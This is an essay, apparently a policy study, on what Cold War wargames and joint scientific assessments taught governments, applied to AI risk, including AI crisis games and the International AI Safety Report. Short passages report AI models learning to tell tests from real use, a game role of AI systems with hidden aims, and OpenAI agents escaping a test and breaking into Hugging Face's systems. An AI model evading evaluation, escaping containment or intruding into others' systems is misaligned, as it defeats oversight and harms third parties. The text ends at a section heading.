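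An official who reads Schelling's work on mutual fear learns that a rival may mistake a precaution for an attack. In a game, the same official might order a precaution for what seem excellent reasons, then learn in that evening's debrief, when the teams read each other's papers, that the other team began loading its bombers in response. Without the debrief, each team would know only its own side of what happened.

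### The Berlin games of 1961

Khrushchev had been pressing the Western powers over West Berlin since 1958, and in August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Schelling spent that summer at RAND preparing a game about Berlin with the economist Alan Ferguson. They described the game at a Harvard meeting in 1988, and *Living in the Question* (Gould, 2003) includes the transcript.

Schelling disliked RAND's existing games about limited war because the organizers decided in advance which weapons were allowed. He thought the two sides in the Korean War had discovered the limits as they fought. He wanted players to do the same, and had tried an open format at MIT with an imaginary crisis in Iran.

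On August 22, nine days after work on the Berlin Wall began, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, invited officials to take part in the game. The plan attached to his memo, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, called for an American team and a Soviet team of four people each, and a slightly smaller control team. The list of possible players included Henry Kissinger, Henry Rowen, and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. News of the game could have been damaging during a real crisis, so Nitze gave it the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning."

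In each of the first four sessions, the two teams wrote their strategies at the same time, setting out their next move, the replies they expected, and how they would respond to each. These strategies let the control team advance events by hours or days to the next difficult decision. After the fourth session, each team received all of the other's papers. The teams assessed the likely outcome separately in the fifth session and discussed the experience together in the sixth.

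The players had to find the best strategy for their side, not imitate Soviet or American leaders, so the game explored what each government could do rather than what it would do. According to the plan, one game could not predict outcomes or test policies, and players would feel free to experiment only if everyone agreed not to take the course of events too seriously.

The Hoover Institution's archive record, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), dates the first game to September 8–11 and a second, at Camp David, to September 29–October 1. Schelling had never seen people so absorbed in an imaginary situation. The players were proud of their judgment in a crisis, and their reputations among colleagues were at stake.

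What struck Ferguson most was "our inability to get a fight started." The control team invented accidents and misunderstandings to keep the crisis going, but the players kept calming it down. Ferguson thought they were afraid of starting an escalation that nobody could stop. Ash Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, suggested at the Harvard meeting that the toughest moves also took longest to carry out, so each team saw the other's milder moves first. (Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's wargaming program, describes some conventional violence between the two sides, which is hard to square with Ferguson's memory. Nobody recalls a nuclear war.)

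Each team was far too confident that the other would understand its signals. Players carefully chose actions for the impression they would make, but the other team missed much of what they meant to convey. Both teams were American and many of the players knew each other, so real Soviet leaders would presumably have missed more.

Schneider says in the Hoover Institution's *Revitalizing History* that both teams thought they had won, which could have taught them a false lesson. A team that believes its firmness worked will probably be firm again, even though the other team may have held back for other reasons. Many Americans made the same mistake after the Cuban missile crisis.

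The games also gave Schelling some evidence of what officials privately believed. Carter objected that the Americans on the Soviet team had played like Americans. Schelling answered that people like Nitze played the Soviet side cautiously, which suggested that they did not expect the Soviet Union to be as bold as they said in speeches. Their caution may also mean that they found it hard to imagine leaders unlike themselves.

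### What the Berlin games changed

Schelling and Ferguson had hoped to learn how the Strategic Air Command would behave in a crisis. The players became so involved in Europe that they never came near using the bombers, and the organizers almost forgot the question.

Ferguson concluded that deterrence worked, although the original plan had warned against drawing such strong conclusions from the course of a game. He found a little support in real events in late October, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the wall, and the confrontation ended peacefully. But a single peaceful ending would also be likely if most crises calmed down and a few did not.

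Any effect the games had on policy is hard to trace. Schelling led the debriefing but never briefed anyone else on the lessons. He assumed that players close to McNamara had talked to him, and he recalled that McNamara had read one of Schelling's papers, on risk-taking in Europe, and used some of its ideas in a 1962 speech. That paper may have drawn more on Schelling's earlier thinking than on the games. Schneider says that players took the lessons "straight to the Cuban Missile Crisis" a year later. They may well have, but officials who played in September 1961 were also managing the real Berlin crisis, and it is hard to separate the two in their recollections.

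Schelling did persuade more senior people to play. In the fall of 1963 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, joined a game about insurgency and then offered to talk to his brother about a two-day exercise on nuclear crises. President Kennedy was killed three weeks later. Schelling said in 1988 that he would not want a president to play anyway, because everyone would be watching for signs of what the president might do in a real crisis.

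### Proud Prophet

Twenty years later, in November 1981, Schelling proposed a superpower crisis game to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Weinberger played in the resulting game, Proud Prophet. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published by the US Army War College, it took a year and a half to prepare, began on June 13, 1983, and involved several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department.

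Weinberger and General John Vessey, Jones's successor, made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins, because Weinberger feared that his presence would affect the play or that the Soviets would hear of it. The American team followed NATO doctrine and a realistic version of the American nuclear war plan. The Soviet team, also made up of Americans, used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling directed the control team.

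The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. Soviet forces and their allies then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded in kind, and the front stabilized for a while.

Both sides then moved to larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Next they fired strategic weapons at military targets, which also damaged nearby cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, but the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union were still untouched. Weinberger followed the doctrine to its last stage and ordered a general nuclear attack. In all, half a billion people died in the game.

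The officials who had adopted the doctrine therefore saw where it could lead. NATO had assumed that Soviet leaders might accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but in the game the Soviet side retaliated.

### How much Proud Prophet changed

Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond American capabilities and dropped them immediately. These included launching missiles on warning of an attack and using nuclear weapons early in a war. If he is right, this is one of the clearest cases in which a wargame changed government policy.

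Most of the evidence about Proud Prophet comes from people who were involved and described it decades later. War Room's account relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2024 article by the journalist William Langewiesche, and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. The Pentagon has declassified its own report on the game, but removed the findings and their practical implications.

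Written policy shows that the government held beliefs the game could have changed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced the idea of a long nuclear war, and Reagan approved a directive that May calling for the ability to sustain one. Showing that the game did change those beliefs would take later guidance that dropped them and private papers in which officials gave the game as a reason. NATO still rehearsed the first use of nuclear weapons in Able Archer five months after the game, though it had probably planned that exercise long before.

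Other experiences were pushing Reagan's administration in the same direction. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* documents Ivy League 82, an exercise in running the government during a nuclear war, and the president's briefing on the war plan. An unnamed CIA official thought a similar exercise, Nine Lives, was partly implausible because about 30 people had to manage a world war, diplomacy with countless countries and a nation of 250 million. Weinberger's doubts could have come from any of these, or from the public argument over nuclear weapons.

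The evidence for the lesson about Soviet behavior is also weak. Karber concluded that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But the Soviet team was American, so the game compared the players' beliefs only with those of other Americans. The Soviet team included intelligence analysts, so its beliefs may have been better informed, but the game could not show that they were true.

Schelling ran both games, and they ended in opposite ways largely because the organizers had set different starting conditions and rules. In 1961 the players started from an incident and could look for any way out. In 1983 they started with an attack on a capital and followed war plans. Neither ending shows how likely a real crisis is to turn into a nuclear war. The finding about signals is more convincing because it appeared in both games. According to the official report on Proud Prophet, what one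 side considers "simple and clear signals are hard for the other side to understand."

### Games as evidence

The choice of players can matter as much as the rules. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that in RAND's political games of the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while social scientists held back. An official who saw only one of those games might have drawn conclusions about war from behavior that reflected the players' department at RAND.

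Repeating a game can reveal more of the possible outcomes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) discusses a game about a war between the United States and China that organizers ran 15 times. Three runs ended in general nuclear war, an outcome that someone who watched only one run would most likely have missed. Because all 15 runs shared the same assumptions, their results don't establish a 20 percent chance of nuclear war in the real world.

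Researchers can learn more from a game by changing one condition and comparing the results. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game designed for this. Its organizers recorded the play for later analysis, and they could change important variables and run the game again. *Next-Generation Wargames* (Reddie et al., 2018) argued that online games could reach far more players than the usual small groups of experts, enough for proper statistical comparisons. However, most online players have no experience advising a president.

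In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue for games as a research method. Games let scholars observe how people make decisions in situations that are rare or have never occurred. Unlike surveys, they also make players argue with teammates and deal with the consequences of their decisions. Scholars still have to choose between realism and control. A detailed scenario holds the attention of senior officials, but so much happens in it that scholars cannot be sure what caused a decision.

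*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider and two colleagues, reports on a crisis game with 580 players. The researchers varied whether teams could hack the other side's nuclear command system and whether their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push players into using nuclear weapons first, although many theorists had expected it to. Teams that could hack the enemy were the greater worry, because they grew overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. This result is useful to officials because it contradicts a plausible theory and does not depend on a single group of players.

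Such experiments measure what people do during a game. There is less evidence on whether players leave with different beliefs. In the 1960s MIT surveyed all 148 people who had played in its games, and 82 replied. Each professional group rated gaming as most useful for its own profession, and most criticism concerned its use in other fields. Players evidently valued the experience, but people can enjoy a game and learn nothing from it, or learn something wrong.

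The experiment with Brazilian mayors suggests a better test. Organizers could choose at random which officials play, then ask players and non-players about the same beliefs before the game and again a year later. They could also check whether the players' departments had changed any plans. Memories like Schelling's can't replace such a comparison, because we don't know what the same officials would have concluded without playing.

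### Exercises about AI

Games are a natural way to think about advanced AI because some of the events that worry researchers have never happened. The longest published experience comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the roles of governments and AI companies. The teams choose policies and invest in research as the technology advances toward AI that could transform society. Facilitators decide the results of the teams' choices.

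*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, summarizes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races between teams were destabilizing, and good outcomes tended to require cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal what their rivals had developed.

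The number of games is a strength, but the facilitators who noticed these patterns also ran the simulated world. If the rules make careful development slower than careless development, racing will look dangerous in almost every game. That assumption may be correct, but running 43 games that share it can't confirm it.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises adapt a format that RAND used for nuclear crises in the 1990s. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The players act as senior American officials advising the president. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND described in its *Infinite Potential* series in 2025, AI systems carry out damaging cyberattacks, and the players don't know who, if anyone, is directing them. The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. A government might retaliate if it suspects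 a foreign rival, but might want that rival's help if it suspects that people have lost control of the AI. The exercise suggests that governments need to find out quickly who or what is behind an attack, which officials can work on without accepting any particular forecast about AI.

Games also contributed to *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and the United States and China race to build better ones. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing it, and has since used similar games to let people explore the scenario. One player usually takes the part of the AI systems, whose real aims the others may not know, which is a good way to show why loss of control is hard to detect. But if early games shape a scenario and later games start from it, agreement among the games is not independent evidence that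 events will go that way.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has used exercises for a narrower purpose, to practice responding to security incidents involving AI. It held two with officials and companies, in June and September 2024, and about 150 people attended the second. The agency drew on both for a guide to sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. This was simple learning at most, but the exercises' influence on policy is much easier to trace than Proud Prophet's. The participants were also closer to the people who would respond to a real incident.

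### Who plays, and what they take home

Proud Prophet was unusual because the defense secretary made the decisions. Most games use deputies, experts or students, who may learn a great deal but have no power to act on it. They can brief their superiors, who then get an argument on paper instead of the experience of playing. Senior players may perform for the audience and avoid the mistakes from which they could learn most, a problem Schelling saw in the case of presidents.

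Players can also learn the opposite of what the organizers intended. Suppose a team playing the United States slows its AI program to make it safer, and a team playing China overtakes it. One player on the American team may conclude that the two countries need an agreement that each can verify, while another may conclude that the United States should have started sooner and never slowed down. The second lesson is simpler and calls for action, and Lebow and Zhang found that lessons of this kind tend to catch on.

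Organizers can help by asking, in a careful debrief, what the other team would have done if the Americans had raced, and whether its members had ever wanted to win. They could then change the rule that decided the outcome and play again, to help players see whether their conclusion depends on that rule.

The answers would be more useful if Chinese officials or experts played China. At the Harvard meeting, after Schelling described how the Soviet team had reasoned, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann said he was now persuaded that Americans shouldn't play Soviets. Schelling replied that one could still learn how the situation would look to the Soviets if they thought about it as Americans do. That is useful, but it leaves out any differences in how the two sides think. Chinese players could show some of the ways Chinese thinking differs, though they would have the same reason as Schelling's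 president to hide what their government would really do.

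## Joint scientific assessments, from test detection to AI

Chinese and American experts who played an AI crisis game together would have to hide what their governments might really do, but they could speak more freely about whether a particular safety test works. Rival governments have sometimes asked their experts to settle such questions and write down what they agree on. The result is a joint scientific assessment, a report on a danger written by experts from several countries under a mandate from their governments.

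### How a joint report is meant to work

Governments begin a joint assessment by agreeing on a mandate, which sets the question and often rules out others. They then choose the authors or let an international body do it. The authors decide which evidence to accept and how to handle disagreement, then deliver the report to the governments. If all goes well, officials in each capital read the same findings and can check them with someone from their own country who helped write the report, so they don't have to trust a rival's scientists.

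An agreed text also makes it harder for leaders to pick whichever expert suits them, which Levy saw as a common problem. But every choice in the process involves a tradeoff. Authors who are close to their governments will get a hearing at home but may feel bound to defend the official position. If everyone has to agree, the text will be hard to dismiss, but the authors may reach agreement by leaving out what matters most. If they can record their disagreements, leaders can again choose the expert they prefer.

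### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the spring of 1958 President Eisenhower refused to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests until scientists had agreed on how to detect secret ones. Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave way in May. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was feasible.

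Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva on July 1. The United States sent the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban; Robert Bacher, who moderately favored one; and a neutral chairman, James Fisk. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said he did not expect them to need political guidance. The Soviet government sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its scientists.

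The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were harder, because an explosion deep enough to trap its fallout can be detected only by the shaking of the ground, and thousands of earthquakes also shake the ground every year. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. If the signal is weak, though, background noise hides this first movement. Seismologists also had records of only one nuclear explosion that had trapped its fallout underground, the American test Rainier, which yielded 1.7 kilotons.

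The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could do the same for events of five kilotons or more. After seven weeks the experts recommended a network based on his plan and called it "workable and effective." They did not settle who would order an inspection when the instrument readings were inconclusive. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, and the Soviet delegates wanted a commission in which each country had a veto.

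Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations within two days of the report. That was unusually quick, but he already leaned toward a ban, and the experts had removed his stated reason for waiting. Their task also made compromise fairly easy. Delegates can settle on a number of posts between 110 and 650 because the right number depends on how much cheating a government is willing to risk. Scientists are more reluctant to compromise on a measurement.

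### New data and an old report

That October the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. The signals were only about 60 percent as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and the first movement was harder to see. American seismologists concluded that what the Geneva experts had written about five-kiloton explosions applied "more nearly to about 20 KT." On December 30 senior officials agreed to reopen the question with Moscow, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

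The agreed report had become awkward for Washington, which had asked for the conference. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records that in January 1959 Dulles thought abandoning the report would leave the country "in a very bad posture." His aide Philip Farley argued that the experts' numbers were not binding, unlike their principle that inspectors must check whatever the instruments could not identify. The Soviet side treated the numbers as binding and resisted the inspections. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, said that the Bible had allowed many interpretations but the Geneva report did not.

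When American and Soviet seismologists met again in November 1959, they looked at the same records and disagreed about almost everything. They argued over whether the American seismograph was good enough and which stations to leave out. They also disagreed about how strong a signal, measured as seismic magnitude, an explosion of a given size produces. The table compares their formulas, in which Y is the yield in kilotons, with two that seismologists published decades later:

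| | Magnitude formula | 1 kiloton | 10 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.65 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 | 4.87 |
| Nevada, published 1981 | 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.73 |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992 | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 5.20 |

Half a unit of magnitude sounds small, but weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The American scientists now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually put it at 3,000. By the later formulas, the right answer for Nevada was about halfway between the two delegations, and a test at the Soviet site would have been easier to detect than either of them thought. (Seismologists used several magnitude scales, so the comparison is rough.)

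The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no reason in the official records to think that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its delegation to stress disagreement. The American physicist Hans Bethe wanted a test ban, but he defended a theory that a country could weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This theory badly hurt the chances of a ban. Apparently, a government's fears can influence how even sincere scientists interpret uncertain data.

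The new American estimates were also far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that monitors would be unable to distinguish 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number had turned out to be about zero. The Geneva report had been closer to the truth than the revision that undercut it. But the superpowers had already left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, partly because of these doubts about monitoring. The dispute also led the Pentagon to raise government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, which helped to resolve it.

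### The conference on surprise attack

Dulles wanted to use the same method to reduce the danger of surprise attack. In July 1958, while the test experts were still meeting, Eisenhower's science adviser, Killian, warned Dulles that it would not work. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, Killian wrote that even unlimited aerial surveillance could give at most 30 minutes' warning of long-range missiles. Earlier warning would have to come from watching preparations, such as the fueling of missiles, and these could not prove that a country meant to attack. The discussion would therefore lead to limits on the weapons themselves, which was a political matter.

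Washington gave its delegation narrow technical instructions anyway. Five countries from each alliance met in Geneva from November 10 to December 18, 1958. The Americans wanted to study methods of observation and inspection, while the Soviet delegates also wanted to discuss disarmament. The two sides never agreed on an agenda, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, complained that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack," because the West's control posts would gather military information on Soviet soil.

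George Kistiakowsky, a member of the American delegation, had a similar worry. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records him telling the president afterward that inspection would show the Soviet Union how the United States deployed and protected its striking forces. If inspection then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great advantage. The delegation had submitted papers in favor of such a system while he privately doubted it. He and his colleagues now thought inspection made sense only together with limits on weapons, which was close to the Soviet delegates' position. William Foster, who led the delegation, reported that its members thought it useless to resume the talks on the old basis.

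The American participants thus learned something from the failed conference, though no agreed text recorded it. The test experts did better that summer partly because they could answer much of their question with instruments. The seismologists of 1959 had an equally technical question but failed to agree. By then, a joint answer would have embarrassed one government or the other.

### Nuclear winter

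In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four other American scientists published a paper, often called TTAPS after their initials, on the climate after a nuclear war. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool much of the world. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the fierce debate the paper started.

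The scientists had announced their findings that fall at a conference that four Soviet colleagues, including Evgeny Velikhov, addressed by satellite from Moscow. The Soviet scientists said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. But the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) concluded that the Soviet work relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models, and that Soviet scientists privately admitted uncertainties that they left out in public. If so, anyone who treated the Soviet findings as independent confirmation was counting one result twice. Scientists from different countries can make the same mistake in a joint assessment if they all use the same model.

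The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) organized a much broader study. No government had ordered it, so it was not quite a joint assessment in the sense used here, but it brought rival experts together. The geographer Gilbert White recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White* that the organizers spent a year getting American and Soviet scientists to take part, having decided not to go ahead without both. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries joined. Michael MacCracken of the Livermore weapons laboratory co-wrote the volume on physical effects, Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues' *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, and the leading Soviet modeler, Vladimir Aleksandrov, collaborated on it. The volume avoided both the mildest and the worst assumptions and still found severe cooling possible. A second volume concluded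 that more people might die of hunger than from the explosions.

Congress had meanwhile told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to report on what nuclear winter meant for American policy. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) wrote that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative all "remain fundamentally sound." Some of his scientific criticism was fair. The TTAPS model could not represent the oceans, which hold much heat, and research for the Pentagon found 30 to 300 times less smoke from burning wildland than TTAPS had assumed. But Weinberger also used the new danger to justify programs he already had. He argued that more accurate weapons would reduce the danger to the climate, and that even a simple missile defense might reduce it more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. That September, a report to the Pentagon noted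 that American planners still did not consider how much smoke each target would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

The CIA expected that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet weapons policy. Because the theory conflicted with Soviet plans for massive strikes, the agency thought Soviet officials would demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. Its analysts suggested watching for bigger food stockpiles as an early sign that Soviet leaders were taking the theory seriously.

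Research on nuclear winter may have impressed some leaders more than it impressed their ministries. In February 1985 President Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war "would wipe out the Earth as we know it." But he had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win one. Gorbachev testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war, the physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report. This is some evidence that the research affected Gorbachev's beliefs, but he had many other reasons to want fewer weapons.

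### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify that the Soviet Union had stopped. Velikhov then suggested that a private organization might do the checking, as von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*. Several groups attended a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Within two months one of them, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, had set up the first of three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

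Many Politburo members disliked the project. When Gorbachev wondered aloud whether to let it go ahead, Velikhov answered, by his own account, that the Americans were "already here!"

The stations showed that Moscow would let Americans put instruments on its soil, which officials had argued about since 1958. American scientists already had good evidence that they could detect small tests. In 1979 a seismic array in Norway had picked up a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the same site, 4,000 kilometers away, while an earthquake was shaking the western Pacific. The House of Representatives called for a joint one-year halt to testing if the Soviet Union accepted inspections. The United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the seismologists deserve only part of the credit. They probably did more to weaken one argument against a test ban than to persuade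 people who opposed a ban for other reasons.

### Nuclear war, ozone and climate

The United Nations published its last broad study of nuclear war's effects in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted for a new one, which Ireland and New Zealand had proposed on behalf of 48 countries. The secretary-general chose 21 scientists, with the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair. They will report in 2027 on how a nuclear war would affect climate, health, farming and economies, over timescales from days to decades.

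France, Russia and Britain voted against the panel. British diplomats said nobody needed it to know that a nuclear war would be devastating. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, takes such opposition as a sign that nuclear-armed states want to keep the facts from the public. These states may also expect campaigners to use the report against deterrence. At the panel's first meeting, one of its deputy chairs, the Nagasaki survivor Masao Tomonaga, told reporters that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless countries gave up deterrence, according to The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). A government that relies on deterrence would consider that a bad start to the panel's work. The American agency responsible for nuclear warheads has paid for a separate study, the National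 Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

Governments act much more on some reports they accept than on others. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. A large international assessment followed in 1986, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. They tightened it several times as expert panels reported new findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reported since 1990, and governments approve its summaries line by line, but the world now emits much more carbon dioxide than it did then. A few companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons and could sell substitutes, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. The cost of acting on a report seems to matter at least as much as whether officials believe it.

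### The two AI panels

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio led both the first full edition, published in January 2025, and the second, published in February 2026. For the first edition, 30 countries, including China and the United States, named advisers, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Britain supplied the staff. Bengio and the writers had the final say over the text, so governments could not remove findings they disliked, but the writers were not to recommend policies.

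The 2025 International AI Safety Report reported broad agreement among its contributors that existing AI systems could not yet escape human control, but wide disagreement about whether this might happen within several years. Officials who wanted to act and officials who wanted to wait could both find support in the text. The 2026 edition added that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The United States declined to back that edition.

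New explosions undercut the conclusions of the 1958 Geneva report about two months after it was finished, and evidence about AI may become outdated almost as fast. In July 2026, five months after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio's team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates between editions.

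The report has had some indirect influence on policy. Experts convened by California's governor cited the first edition in 2025, and the state legislature referred to their work when it passed a frontier AI transparency law later that year. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes using the report's three groups of risks (misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs) as a framework for official talks between China and the United States. Xiao thinks that early cooperation is most likely on misuse by terrorists and criminals, and that the main obstacles are more political than technical.

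The United Nations has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from the secretary-general's list. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity for three years, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, although two of the members are American. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

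The UN panel can claim to represent more of the world than Bengio's report, but its mandate is much wider. It has to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks every year, which may leave less room for hard technical questions such as loss of control. Bengio belongs to both groups, which could help them avoid accidental contradictions but also makes any agreement between them less independent.

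### Whether reports change what officials believe

There is little clear evidence that any of these reports changed a leader's mind. Eisenhower leaned toward a test ban before the experts met, and Weinberger interpreted nuclear winter to fit policies he had already chosen. The person who most clearly changed his mind was Kistiakowsky, a participant. People who spend weeks arguing over the evidence probably learn more than those who read the summary, which is a reason to choose authors who will later advise their governments.

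Reports can also constrain officials who do not believe them, as the Geneva report constrained Dulles in 1959. Governments may refuse to endorse a report partly to avoid this constraint. That could help explain why the United States withheld its support from the AI report in 2026, though the administration's general dislike of international bodies is enough to explain it.

Rival governments may need shared terms before they can negotiate, and a report can supply those even if it does nothing else. Xiao's three groups of risks would at least let Chinese and American officials list the risks they are discussing.

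## What governments have learned about AI risk so far

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, in Geneva. They had no agreed list of risks, and the two delegations had come to talk about different things. Governments had begun to treat advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe only in 2023. The record since then is short and nearly all public, so it shows what officials have said and done more clearly than what they believe.

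### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Eight days later Britain announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. The statement can't have been the only cause, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies the week before it appeared.

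The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In October, Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control.

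Within about five months of the statement, all three governments had acknowledged the danger in writing. The declaration was easy to agree to because it committed nobody to a particular action. Biden's order is better evidence that his government believed in the danger, because it put legal duties on American companies that were competing with Chinese ones.

### Geneva and the nuclear accord

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California that November. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans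 wanted a detailed discussion of extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted relief from export controls. The talks drifted into politics and trade.

The 1958 conference on surprise attack had failed because of a similar mismatch. Both accounts of the Geneva AI talks are American, and a Chinese official might fairly have answered that it is hard to discuss safety with a government that is trying to hold back China's whole AI industry.

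On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China to match it. China may have changed its mind, or it may have agreed to state what it already thought. Neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted.

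China and the US held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after their talks in Geneva, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China.

### The turn away from safety in 2025

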